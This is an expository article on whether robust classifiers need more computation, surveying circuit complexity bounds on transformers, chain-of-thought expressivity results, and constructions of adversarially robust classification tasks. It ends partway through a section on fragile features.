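# Chain-of-thought expressivity and the complexity of robust classifiers

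## What robust classification, circuit complexity and chain of thought are

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, can compute more functions if they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers don't yet know whether this extra computing power can help a model withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier err.

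Machine learning researchers study classifiers under attack, and some argue that a classifier that withstands attack must be more complex than an ordinary one. Complexity theorists study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits. "Complex" does not always mean the same thing in the two fields, which causes much of the difficulty in relating the two topics.

### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

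A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label, such as the digit in a picture. The input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, so it is a point in d-dimensional space. Inputs and their correct labels y are drawn from a probability distribution D. The standard loss of f is the probability that f mislabels an input drawn from D.

Adversarial loss is stricter. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, defines it as

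$$\mathrm{AdvLoss}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\right]$$

where Δ is the perturbation and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the classifier errs and 0 if it does not. Because of the maximum, an input counts as an error if even one allowed perturbation of it fools the classifier. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Under this particular budget the adversary may change every coordinate of the input, each by at most ε, so the allowed inputs fill a square around x in two dimensions and a cube in three. For text, a natural budget is the number of characters or words that the adversary may replace. A robust classifier is one whose adversarial loss is close to zero.

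A robust classifier can exist only if the perturbation budget is small enough. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if pixels run from 0 to 1 and the adversary may shift each by more than 0.5, it can turn any picture a uniform grey. A robustness guarantee also covers only the perturbations it specifies, and Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that these might not include the natural drift of real data.

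A common defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed examples. Earlier researchers often found the perturbations in a single step. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack of many steps and treated training as two nested searches. For each training example, the inner search looks for the most damaging perturbation, and the outer search adjusts the network's weights to reduce the damage. Their results on handwritten digits illustrate the gap between the two kinds of loss. A network trained in the ordinary way labelled 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack with ε = 0.3. An adversarially trained network still labelled 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack in their tests.

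Random noise does much less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. For example, if a classifier adds up n coordinates, random changes of up to ε in each one mostly cancel and move the sum by roughly ε√n, while an adversary who shifts every coordinate by ε in the same direction moves it by εn. Nakkiran says a theory has to explain this contrast, since current methods easily produce classifiers that withstand noise.

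The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's label changes. An input is safe only if its label is correct and the boundary stays out of the square or cube around it. This requirement can force the boundary to take a more complicated shape. For example, a horizontal line at height ½ separates blue points at (0, 0) and (10, 0) from a red point at (5, 1). With a perturbation budget of ε = 1, each point sits at the centre of a square two units wide. The squares do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but the line cuts through all three. No other straight line works either. The horizontal line passes through a blue square, a red one and another blue one, so the label has to change twice along it, and a straight boundary allows at most one change. A V-shaped boundary that passes under the red square and over the blue ones works. If the row continues to n points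 of alternating colour, the horizontal line still separates the points, but a robust boundary needs at least n − 1 straight pieces.

Mądry and colleagues draw a similar picture, but it only shows what can happen. With a budget below ½, the straight line in the example would also have been robust. How much more complex the boundary must be for robustness therefore depends on how far apart the classes lie compared with the budget. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) argues that something similar happens with images, where a network large enough for ordinary training may be too small for adversarial training when the classes lie closer together. On smoothed pictures of digits, accuracy on clean images stayed about the same while accuracy under attack fell. The paper adds that firmer statements need more research.

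### Circuits and complexity classes

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of its inputs, such as AND, OR or NOT. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through between an input and the output. If every gate computes as soon as its inputs are ready, depth measures how long the circuit takes and size measures its total work.

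One circuit handles inputs of one length only, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They usually add that one simple procedure must generate the whole family. Otherwise the circuits could have answers built in that no algorithm can compute. Four classes matter for transformers:

| Class | Functions computed by | Example |
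|---|---|---|
| AC0 | circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | the same circuits with majority gates added, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | deciding whether more than half of n bits are 1 |
| NC1 | circuits whose depth grows as the logarithm of n, with gates of at most two inputs | multiplying a list of n permutations of five objects |
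| P | algorithms that run in polynomial time | finding the output of a given circuit on a given input |

Each class contains the ones above it. AC0 lies in TC0 by definition. TC0 lies in NC1 because a tree of two-input gates with depth about log n can replace an AND gate with n inputs, and a more complex circuit, also of logarithmic depth, can replace a majority gate. NC1 lies in P because an algorithm can evaluate the circuit gate by gate.

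Much of the theory of transformers uses the permutation product problem. A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them, and multiplying a list of permutations means carrying them out one after another and reporting the final arrangement. A circuit can do this in parallel by multiplying neighbouring pairs all at once, which halves the list, and then repeating, so 1,024 permutations take ten rounds. Nobody has found a way to do it in a fixed number of rounds for lists of any length. The problem is also complete for NC1, which means that constant-depth circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. If TC0 circuits could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The circuit evaluation problem in the table is likewise complete for P.

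Of the three steps in this chain, only the one from AC0 to TC0 is known to be strict. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) cite the proof that no AC0 circuit family computes majority, and list whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates might therefore be able to do everything a polynomial-time algorithm can, though hardly any complexity theorist believes this.

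AI-produced mathematics in 2026 has not settled whether TC0 differs from NC1 or P. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results by an unreleased OpenAI model as of 7 October, contains 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, but none is titled as a separation of TC0 from either class. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that concerns polynomials built by addition and multiplication. Lance Fortnow calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), but says that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Even when a theorem confines fixed-depth transformers to TC0, the claim that they cannot multiply long lists of permutations therefore still depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

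### How a transformer produces a token

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step computes, for every position, a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Constant-depth circuits are a good comparison for a forward pass because the number of layers, L, doesn't depend on the input's length, and the model can process all positions within a layer in parallel.

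With chain of thought, the model appends each token it produces to its input and runs again with the same weights. If it produces the token F(w) for the text w, it next reads w followed by F(w), and it continues this way until a final pass gives the answer, which for a classifier is a label. Each pass depends on the token from the pass before, so a model with L layers that writes t intermediate tokens can carry out roughly tL layer computations in sequence, compared with only L for a direct answer. How much power the model gains depends on how fast t grows with the length of the input.

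Results about this gain concern expressivity, the set of functions that a model can compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. These results tend not to consider perturbations. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that limits on a transformer's weights or Lipschitz constant control how it responds to perturbed inputs, but their survey leaves such limits out. The Lipschitz constant is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Without these limits, a proof that some transformer computes a function may rely on weights that make its output change sharply when a vector changes slightly.

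### What "more complex" can mean

The claim that robust classifiers must be more complex can mean at least four things. A robust classifier might take longer to run or need a deeper circuit. It might need more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its decision boundary might have a more complicated shape, which for many networks can be measured by counting the boundary's flat pieces. Or a learner might need more examples to find the classifier.

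A classifier can be complex by one of these measures and simple by another. In the row of red and blue points, the robust boundary has more pieces as the row grows, but a short, fast program that stores only a few numbers can trace it at any length by reducing the horizontal coordinate modulo 10 and applying the same V each time. A table of the correct labels for a million stored points has many parameters but little depth, because a circuit can compare the input with all the entries at once. The number of examples needed reflects how hard a classifier is to find more than how complex it is, since two classifiers of the same form can take very different amounts of data to find.

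Chain of thought adds running time and serial depth but no parameters or training examples, so what it could contribute to robust classification depends heavily on which kind of complexity is meant.

Nakkiran distinguished three hypotheses for why robust classifiers are hard to obtain. He assumed that such classifiers exist, since people recognise images robustly.

(A) Schmidt and colleagues proposed the explanation that learning a robust classifier takes more samples than learning an ordinary one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes their model, in which a single example is enough to learn a good ordinary classifier but a robust one takes on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of input coordinates. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn later showed that the gap is at most polynomial under reasonable assumptions.

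(B) Learning a robust classifier takes more computation during training. Bubeck and his co-authors proposed this and constructed a task in which a robust classifier exists but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn it, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

(C) The robust classifier itself has to be more complex. Nakkiran gave what he believed were the first theoretical examples of this, including one where every robust classifier needs exponential running time.

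Hypothesis (C) also had some experimental support. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Larger networks reached lower adversarial loss. But the researchers enlarged the digit networks by widening their layers, which adds parameters, adds arithmetic and allows a more intricate boundary, so the result cannot show which of these the small networks lacked.

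The hypotheses can also be true at the same time. For example, Nakkiran suggests that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, might fail to find robust networks even though they exist. This could count as a weakness of the learning algorithm under (B), or as a sign under (C) that the networks it finds are too simple.

These hypotheses suggest three views of why classifiers lack robustness. On the computation view, a robust classifier needs more computation per input, which chain of thought might supply. On the parameter view, it needs more parameters, which chain of thought doesn't add. On the learning view, simple robust classifiers exist but training fails to find them, so a model that can express more functions may be no closer to a robust one.

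## What serial reasoning steps add to a transformer's computing power

On the computation view, chain of thought can help a classifier only if it lets a transformer compute functions that one forward pass cannot, and as far as anyone can tell, it does. A transformer that answers immediately can compute only functions in TC0, while one that first writes enough intermediate tokens can compute everything in P. The number of tokens needed and the certainty of the gap depend on how theorists model the transformer, especially how many bits they allow for each number.

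### Why one forward pass stays in TC0

Most proofs assume logarithmic precision, which means that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the model has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. That is just enough to identify one of the n positions or to count up to n. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the usual argument, which builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and then joins the circuits.

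1. For every pair of positions i and j, the model computes a positive score s_ij for how well they match. This means multiplying and adding a few numbers of O(log n) bits. Such numbers have only polynomially many possible values, so a constant-depth circuit can look up the result in a table, and it can do so for all n² pairs at once.
2. The attention step at position i then averages the positions' vectors v_j, with these scores as weights:

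$$a_i = \frac{\sum_j s_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

Attention requires adding up to n numbers, which AC0 circuits cannot do in general because it involves counting. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do both the addition and the division that attention requires. The feed-forward network handles only a few short numbers at a time, so constant depth is enough for it too.

If one layer needs a circuit of depth c, L layers need depth cL. Neither c nor L grows with n, so a polynomial-size, constant-depth circuit with majority gates can compute the whole forward pass.

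The TC0 bound is tight. If an attention head gives equal weight to n bits, it outputs the share of ones, and a feed-forward network can compute majority by comparing that share with ½. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers with logarithmic precision compute exactly TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input. Earlier proofs of the bound assumed that the model adds all n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, but real hardware rounds after every addition, so the total depends on the order of addition. The paper shows that the bound still holds with this rounding for fixed-point numbers, and leaves the floating-point case open.

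Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16, however long the input is. Li and colleagues proved that this constant precision lowers the bound to AC0. To see why, suppose a model can store only the whole numbers from 0 to 3 and rounds anything larger down to 3. Adding ones then gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on. The total is enough to tell whether there were at least three ones, but not whether there were 50 or 51. An AC0 circuit can also check for at least three ones, by trying every group of three inputs. Real formats have the same problem at larger numbers. LLaMA 2 reads up to 4,096 tokens in a 16-bit format that has no number between 256 and 258, so adding 1 to 256 changes nothing.

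The proof treats a sum as a machine that reads numbers one at a time and stores only the rounded total. Rounded addition preserves order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it stays so after the machine adds the same number to both. If a block of numbers raises the total from a to b, adding the block again therefore gives a total of at least b, not a. This means that repeating a block cannot make the total alternate between two values, which it would have to do to track parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd). AC0 circuits can simulate every finite machine that never cycles in this way.

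Since no AC0 circuit computes parity, a fixed-depth transformer with constant precision fails at it on long enough inputs. On short inputs, 16-bit precision behaves much like logarithmic precision, and Li and colleagues trained small transformers to do modular addition without intermediate steps.

### The permutation product, one step at a time

The permutation product problem shows what a chain of thought changes. Write each permutation as a row of five numbers. To multiply a row σ by a row π, read the numbers in π from left to right and take the entries of σ at those places. In the notation of Li and colleagues, σ∘π = (σ_π1, …, σ_π5). With four permutations, a chain that writes one running product per step looks like this:

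| Step | Next permutation | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 3 4 5 1 | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| 2 | 2 1 3 4 5 | 3 2 4 5 1 |
| 3 | 1 2 3 5 4 | 3 2 4 1 5 |
| 4 | 3 1 2 4 5 | 4 3 2 1 5 |

In step 2, the next permutation begins with 2 and 1, so the new product takes the second entry of the old product, then the first, and leaves the other three in place. Step 3 swaps the last two entries. Step 4 moves the third entry to the front, which gives the answer, 4 3 2 1 5.

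Each step needs only the previous running product and one new permutation. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 such pairs, so a feed-forward network of fixed size can store all the results, and the same network works for a list of any length. But the model must take one step per permutation, and a mistake in one running product carries into the later ones.

Without a chain, the model could multiply the permutations in pairs. The first two give 3 2 4 5 1, the last two give 3 1 2 5 4, and the product of these is 4 3 2 1 5. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. Adding numbers modulo 7 is easier because the order doesn't matter, so the model can add everything at once and reduce the total at the end. By contrast, swapping the first two permutations in the table changes the running product after step 2 to 1 3 4 5 2. Permutations of four or fewer objects still break down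 into parts that behave like modular addition, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply them, but this breakdown fails with five objects.

### What chains of different lengths can compute

Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that chain of thought lets transformers solve particular problems that they probably cannot solve directly, including one that is complete for P. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave the first general account of how the gain depends on the number of steps. If CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens, then

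$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

Here TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard model of a step-by-step computer, can solve within that amount of time or memory. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a Turing machine can do the transformer's work in about t(n)² + n² steps. For different chain lengths, this gives:

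| Intermediate tokens | Enough for | No more than |
|---|---|---|
| about log n | no problem known to need them | problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| about n | every task a finite automaton can do, and every linear-time Turing machine computation | problems solvable with memory proportional to n |
| polynomial in n | all of P | P |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and remembers one of finitely many states, as in the permutation example. With about n² tokens, a transformer can also decide whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another.

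The left-hand inclusion comes from a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved along its tape. To find the symbol the machine now reads, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the current position on the tape, then looks for the last token that wrote there. But attention computes averages rather than sums, so position 3 appears as 0.3 after 10 tokens and as 0.15 after 20. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with one divided by the number of tokens, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). Both pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical when the model scales them to the same length, and an attention head can match them.

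This construction uses logarithmic precision and three idealisations. Each attention head gives equal weight to the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest, whereas real models spread some weight over every position. A position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself. Each part of a layer may apply a linear projection before normalising, for example to pick out a few coordinates of a vector, while standard models normalise the whole vector. The upper bounds hold with or without these idealisations.

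Li and colleagues related the number of steps to the size of a circuit instead, proving that a constant-depth, constant-precision transformer with T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, for any T polynomial in n. The transformer computes one gate per token, so its own depth can stay constant however deep the circuit is. Its position vectors store the circuit's wiring, including each gate's type and the locations of its inputs. Attention retrieves the input values, the feed-forward network combines them, and the model writes the result as a token. Suppose the circuit computes NOT x₁ and then the AND of that result and x₂. On the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate, looks up this token along with x₂, and writes 1 for the AND gate.

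The theorem requires position vectors whose dimension grows as log n, because otherwise the model could not distinguish the positions. It also allows a different transformer for each input length, because each length has its own circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer is the same for all lengths, but it needs more precision and the less common architecture.

Li and colleagues also showed that with about log n chain-of-thought tokens, for an input of n tokens, a transformer still can't compute anything outside TC0, or outside AC0 at constant precision. With 1,024 input tokens and a chain of ten binary tokens, for example, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the transformer would generate. For chains that grow faster than log n, the number of possibilities grows faster than any polynomial,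 so a polynomial-size circuit can't check them all.

### Experiments on serial problems

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained small transformers of different depths from scratch, for up to a million updates on fresh examples. They trained some models to give only the final answer and others to write the intermediate results first. A third group received the intermediate results as extra training labels but could not write them out and read them back. This group controlled for the extra information that a chain of thought provides during training, which might otherwise have explained any advantage.

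Only models with a chain of thought did well at computing products of permutations of five objects. Models without one mostly got about 20% of the answers right, which is no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

Another task was iterated squaring, where the model starts from a number r and repeatedly squares it, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p below 1,000. For r = 3 and p = 7, the results are 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on. Cryptographers conjecture that this computation has no parallel shortcut under certain conditions, although small primes do not meet those conditions. A single layer was enough for a transformer that used a chain of thought, but the task was difficult for models without a chain.

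The last serial task was to evaluate a random circuit, which is a P-complete problem. The input used four tokens per gate, and the chain repeated this list with the gates' values filled in. Chains again did better than the extra labels, especially in shallow models. On addition modulo 7, which is easy to do in parallel, shallow models with the extra labels performed adequately on inputs of moderate length, and the chain helped mainly on long inputs.

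The scoring favoured the models without a chain, since a model with one got credit only if it predicted every token of the chain correctly. The results fit the theory well, but the researchers designed each chain by hand and trained the models on it. The results therefore show that a model can learn a useful chain when someone supplies it, but not that it would discover one on its own.

### Which results depend on TC0 differing from NC1

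At constant precision, the advantage of chain of thought is proved outright. Every problem in NC1, including parity, reduces to the permutation product problem. Since parity is not in AC0, the permutation product problem isn't either. A fixed-depth transformer with constant precision therefore fails on long enough lists of permutations, while one that writes a running product succeeds.

At logarithmic precision, the same comparison depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they were equal, the linear chain would give no advantage on this problem. Polynomially long chains would still add computing power as long as TC0 differs from P, which is a weaker assumption.

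Whether TC0 and NC1 differ appears to be still an open question in December 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that nobody knew whether TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. NC1 lies between those two classes, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have settled this. The November proof of VP ≠ VNP did not separate TC0 from NC1. Most complexity theorists expect them to differ, but the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that a standard satisfiability problem takes exponential time, was also widely believed until it was refuted in October 2026.

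### How long a chain has to be

The theorems so far show that chains of a certain length are sufficient. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how short a sufficient chain can be. Its results apply to transformers in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position, and they do not rely on any unproved conjecture.

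For parity, they proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input. The proof needs more than the facts that every bit matters and each head reads only one position, because the AND function also depends on every bit, and a single head can compute it without a chain by looking for a 0. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that they draw attention away from the rest, after which every number inside the model depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits for each of its tokens determines the whole chain, and with it the answer, while many bits are still free. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

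A similar argument shows that computing the middle digit of the product of two n-digit numbers or the median of n numbers requires a chain of at least linear length. Deciding whether a path exists in a directed graph with E edges and V vertices takes on the order of E log V tokens. Any task that a finite automaton can do either is in AC0 and needs no chain, or needs a chain of at least linear length. In this model of attention, the permutation product therefore needs a linear chain whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

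Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with inputs of up to 500 bits, and shortened the chain by keeping only every k-th step. The models succeeded when k was at most about 3. On graphs of 5 to 35 points, models without a chain performed at chance level on all but the smallest, while models with a chain of the predicted length reached perfect accuracy. The reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which had not been trained on the researchers' chains, wrote chains whose length grew at least linearly with input size on parity and multiplication.

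The bounds are for the worst input of each length and do not apply to every kind of transformer. Parity is in TC0, so a transformer with averaging attention and logarithmic precision can in principle compute it without a chain, but training rarely produces this solution for long inputs. It is still unknown whether some other model of attention allows chains that are both much shorter and learnable.

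### Serial steps, parallel samples and hidden steps

A model can also use extra inference-time compute in parallel, for example by writing many short chains and taking a majority vote. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think!* that this cannot replace a long chain on some problems. In their task, a starting point in a graph connects to exactly one of two targets, and the model has to identify which. One chain of polynomial length is enough, since it can search the graph step by step. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than random guessing, provided TC0 does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory. This is because each short chain fits into a TC0 circuit, and the vote adds only one more majority gate.

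Their experiments used graphs with a series of junctions, each with a short route, a long route and sometimes a dead end. They trained four-layer transformers on three kinds of chain. One kind listed only the shortest route, another listed a route that a search had found, and the longest recorded the whole search, including wrong turns. With five levels of junctions, the model trained on full searches always produced a valid route to a target. The model trained on found routes did so in 11.16% of cases, and the model trained on shortest routes in 0.0%.

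The shortest-route model could not determine which way to go at a junction, so it had to guess. With d levels, a random search follows the shortest route with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), which is 1 in 768 for d = 5. An even chance of one success would take over 500 independent attempts, and each extra level multiplies that number by four. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved a similar exponential gap, but only for a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point, not for real transformers. Their results also concern only graph connectivity. Once the chain was long enough, additional samples became the more efficient way to improve accuracy.

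Extra tokens are not enough if they carry no information. A padded transformer receives filler symbols, such as a row of dots, which give it more room for parallel work. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that transformers with polynomially many filler symbols compute exactly AC0 at constant precision and exactly TC0 at logarithmic precision, where both classes are restricted to circuits that a simple procedure can generate. The type of attention and the length of the vectors make no difference, provided each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. Padding therefore lets a transformer compute everything in the class set by its precision, but nothing outside it. In the hard-attention model of Amiri and colleagues, computing parity with dots would take more of them than any polynomial in the input length.

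A transformer can also repeat its computation without writing tokens. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times, and a latent chain of thought feeds a vector back into the model instead of a token. Svete and colleagues showed that a padded transformer with logarithmic precision can compute exactly TC^k, the functions of threshold circuits with depth (log n)^k, if the number of loops grows as (log n)^k. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) obtains the same class for looped transformers and latent chains whose vectors may grow with the input. An ordinary chain with (log n)^k tokens stays within TC^(k−1).

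A token holds a bounded amount of information, while the vectors passed between loops can hold many intermediate results at once, so a loop can evaluate a whole level of a circuit and a token only a single gate. In Xu and Sato's experiments with lists of 64 elements from a group like the permutations of five objects, a looped transformer scored 0.8% with four loops and 100% with six. Multiplying 64 elements in pairs also takes six rounds. A transformer with a chain of thought scored 0.8% with 16 tokens and 100% with 32. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4%, while 64 tokens gave only 82.5%. Comparing the number of loops with the number of tokens somewhat favors the loops, because each loop recomputes the entire sequence, although Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar on modern hardware.

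Ordinary chains have one advantage over latent steps, which are deterministic. A model can choose a chain's tokens at random, so it can run randomised algorithms, such as sampling to estimate how many solutions a formula has. Xu and Sato proved that, if there are counting problems of a certain kind for which only randomised methods are fast, chains can approximate some counts that latent steps cannot.

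### The serial depth of real models

Most of these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a real model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated concrete numbers for opaque serial depth, which they define as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between two points people can interpret, such as one token and the next. An operation on one or two numbers counts as one step, and adding n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

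For Google's Gemma 3 models, the opaque depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 11,662 for the largest (27 billion). The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for an input of T tokens, so doubling the input adds only 20 steps. Writing 1,000 tokens raises the limit on serial steps a thousandfold, to about 11.7 million. If the model passed vectors from step to step instead of tokens, the opaque depth would grow with the number of steps, because nobody could read the intermediate results.

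A larger model can have less depth than a smaller one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also examined a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, of which it uses only 11 billion for each token. Their automatic calculator gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. All these figures are upper limits that follow from the architecture. A trained model may use much less of its depth, and a more efficient circuit might do the same work in fewer steps.

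The logarithm matters little at realistic lengths. Multiplying 131,072 permutations in pairs takes 17 rounds, and the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers. The TC0 bound therefore does not rule out that a large model could, in a single pass, multiply any list short enough for it to read, if training found the right weights. In tasks such as evaluating a deep circuit, the number of rounds can grow in proportion to the input, so it exceeds a fixed number of layers much sooner. For a classifier of realistic size, chain of thought would perform computation that a single pass could not mainly if robust classification resembled these tasks.

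## The view that robust classifiers need more computation, which chain of thought can supply

On some classification tasks, a single forward pass can label every ordinary input correctly, but withstanding an adversary as well requires a longer serial computation. The known examples are artificial, but they are the strongest support for the view that robust classifiers need more computation. The evidence from real images is less direct.

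### Larger networks for images

Mądry and colleagues tested whether a more complicated boundary requires a larger network. They began with a very small network for classifying handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units. Filters are small pattern detectors that a convolutional layer slides across the picture. The researchers then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. After four doublings, the network had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, and it labelled 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest attack.

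They also used CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared one network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. After ordinary training, the wide network labelled 95.2% of photographs correctly. After adversarial training with a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, it labelled 87.3% of unperturbed photographs correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Even without adversarial training, larger networks were somewhat more robust to one-step attacks, especially those with small budgets.

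Widening a network adds parameters and arithmetic together. A layer with ten times as many inputs and outputs has a hundred times as many weights and does a hundred times as much arithmetic. These experiments kept the number of layers fixed, and with it the number of sequential steps, which is almost exactly what a chain of thought would change.

Other researchers doubted that more capacity makes a network more robust. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argued that the digit networks left much of their capacity unused, and that surplus capacity makes a network less robust. It cited earlier work in which a very simple classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the nearest average, was unaffected by adversarial examples if properly regularised. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that larger networks resisted attacks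 that follow the network's gradient, but were more vulnerable to an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner. It explained that larger networks have smaller gradients, which makes the first kind of attack less effective. Mądry and colleagues had tried a gradient-based version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on their finished digit network, which still labelled 94.0% of images correctly. This answers the objection only in part, because the attack still relied on gradients.

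### A task where rounding is enough

Nakkiran constructed tasks for which one can say exactly what a robust classifier has to compute. In the simpler one, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of the input's n coordinates agrees with the label slightly more often than not:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.51\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.49\end{cases}$$

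A linear classifier can add up the coordinates and output the sign of the sum. Suppose n = 10,000 and the label is +1. Each coordinate is 0.02 on average, so the sum has a mean of 200. Its standard deviation is about √10,000 = 100. The classifier errs if the sum falls below zero, two standard deviations below the mean, which happens for about 2.3% of inputs.

An adversary with a budget of ε = ½ can move the sum by 5,000, which is 25 times its mean. Much smaller budgets also suffice, while random noise does little harm:

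| Perturbation of each coordinate | Effect on the sum | Errors of the plain sum | Errors after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| random, up to ½ | standard deviation rises from 100 to 104 | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| adversarial, up to 0.02 | shifts by 200 | 50% | 2.3% |
| adversarial, up to 0.05 | shifts by 500 | 99.9% | 2.3% |
| adversarial, up to ½ | shifts by 5,000 | practically 100% | 2.3% |

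The last column shows that rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 first makes the classifier robust. An adversary with a budget of ½ cannot change the classifier's output, because a coordinate that started at +1 is still at least ½ and rounds back to +1.

Choosing other weights for the sum does not help much. A linear classifier with weights w has an average margin of at most 0.02 times the total size of its weights, |w₁| + … + |wₙ|, and the adversary can reduce the margin by ε times the same total. A classifier can protect itself by reading fewer coordinates, but it then loses accuracy. One that reads a single coordinate is immune to shifts of up to ½, but it is wrong 49% of the time. Nakkiran proved that for linear classifiers that add up a chosen subset of the coordinates,

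$$\mathrm{AdvLoss}(f) + \mathrm{StdLoss}(f)^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

where γ is a positive constant that depends on ε. As the standard loss approaches 0, the adversarial loss therefore has to approach 1. Rounding removes this trade-off. Nakkiran suggests that something similar could explain why adversarial training usually costs ordinary accuracy, as it did on CIFAR10. The data might allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, while the classifiers in use are too restricted to manage it.

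Robust classification in this task requires only slightly more computation than a linear classifier, and it doesn't need a chain of thought. A circuit can round all the coordinates at once and then take a majority, so the task is in TC0, and a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can do it in one pass.

### Erasing a fragile feature

Nakkiran's other construction allows the gap to be as large as one likes. It uses a function g that takes n bits and returns one bit. To generate an example, draw a string z of n random bits and set

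$$x = (\varepsilon\, g(z),\; z), \qquad y = g(z).$$

An ordinary classifier needs only the first coordinate, which is 0 when the label is 0 and ε when the label is 1. The adversary may shift every coordinate by up to ε, so it can set the first one to 0 on every input. The first coordinate is a fragile feature, a part of the input that reveals the label but can be erased by a small perturbation. If ε is below ½, the classifier can still recover the bits of z by rounding. A robust classifier therefore exists, but it has to compute g(z).

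The choice of g alone determines how much harder robust classification becomes. g must be average-case hard, meaning that any classifier with limited resources fails on a large share of random inputs. Worst-case hardness is not enough, because a classifier that fails only on a few rare strings still has a small adversarial loss.

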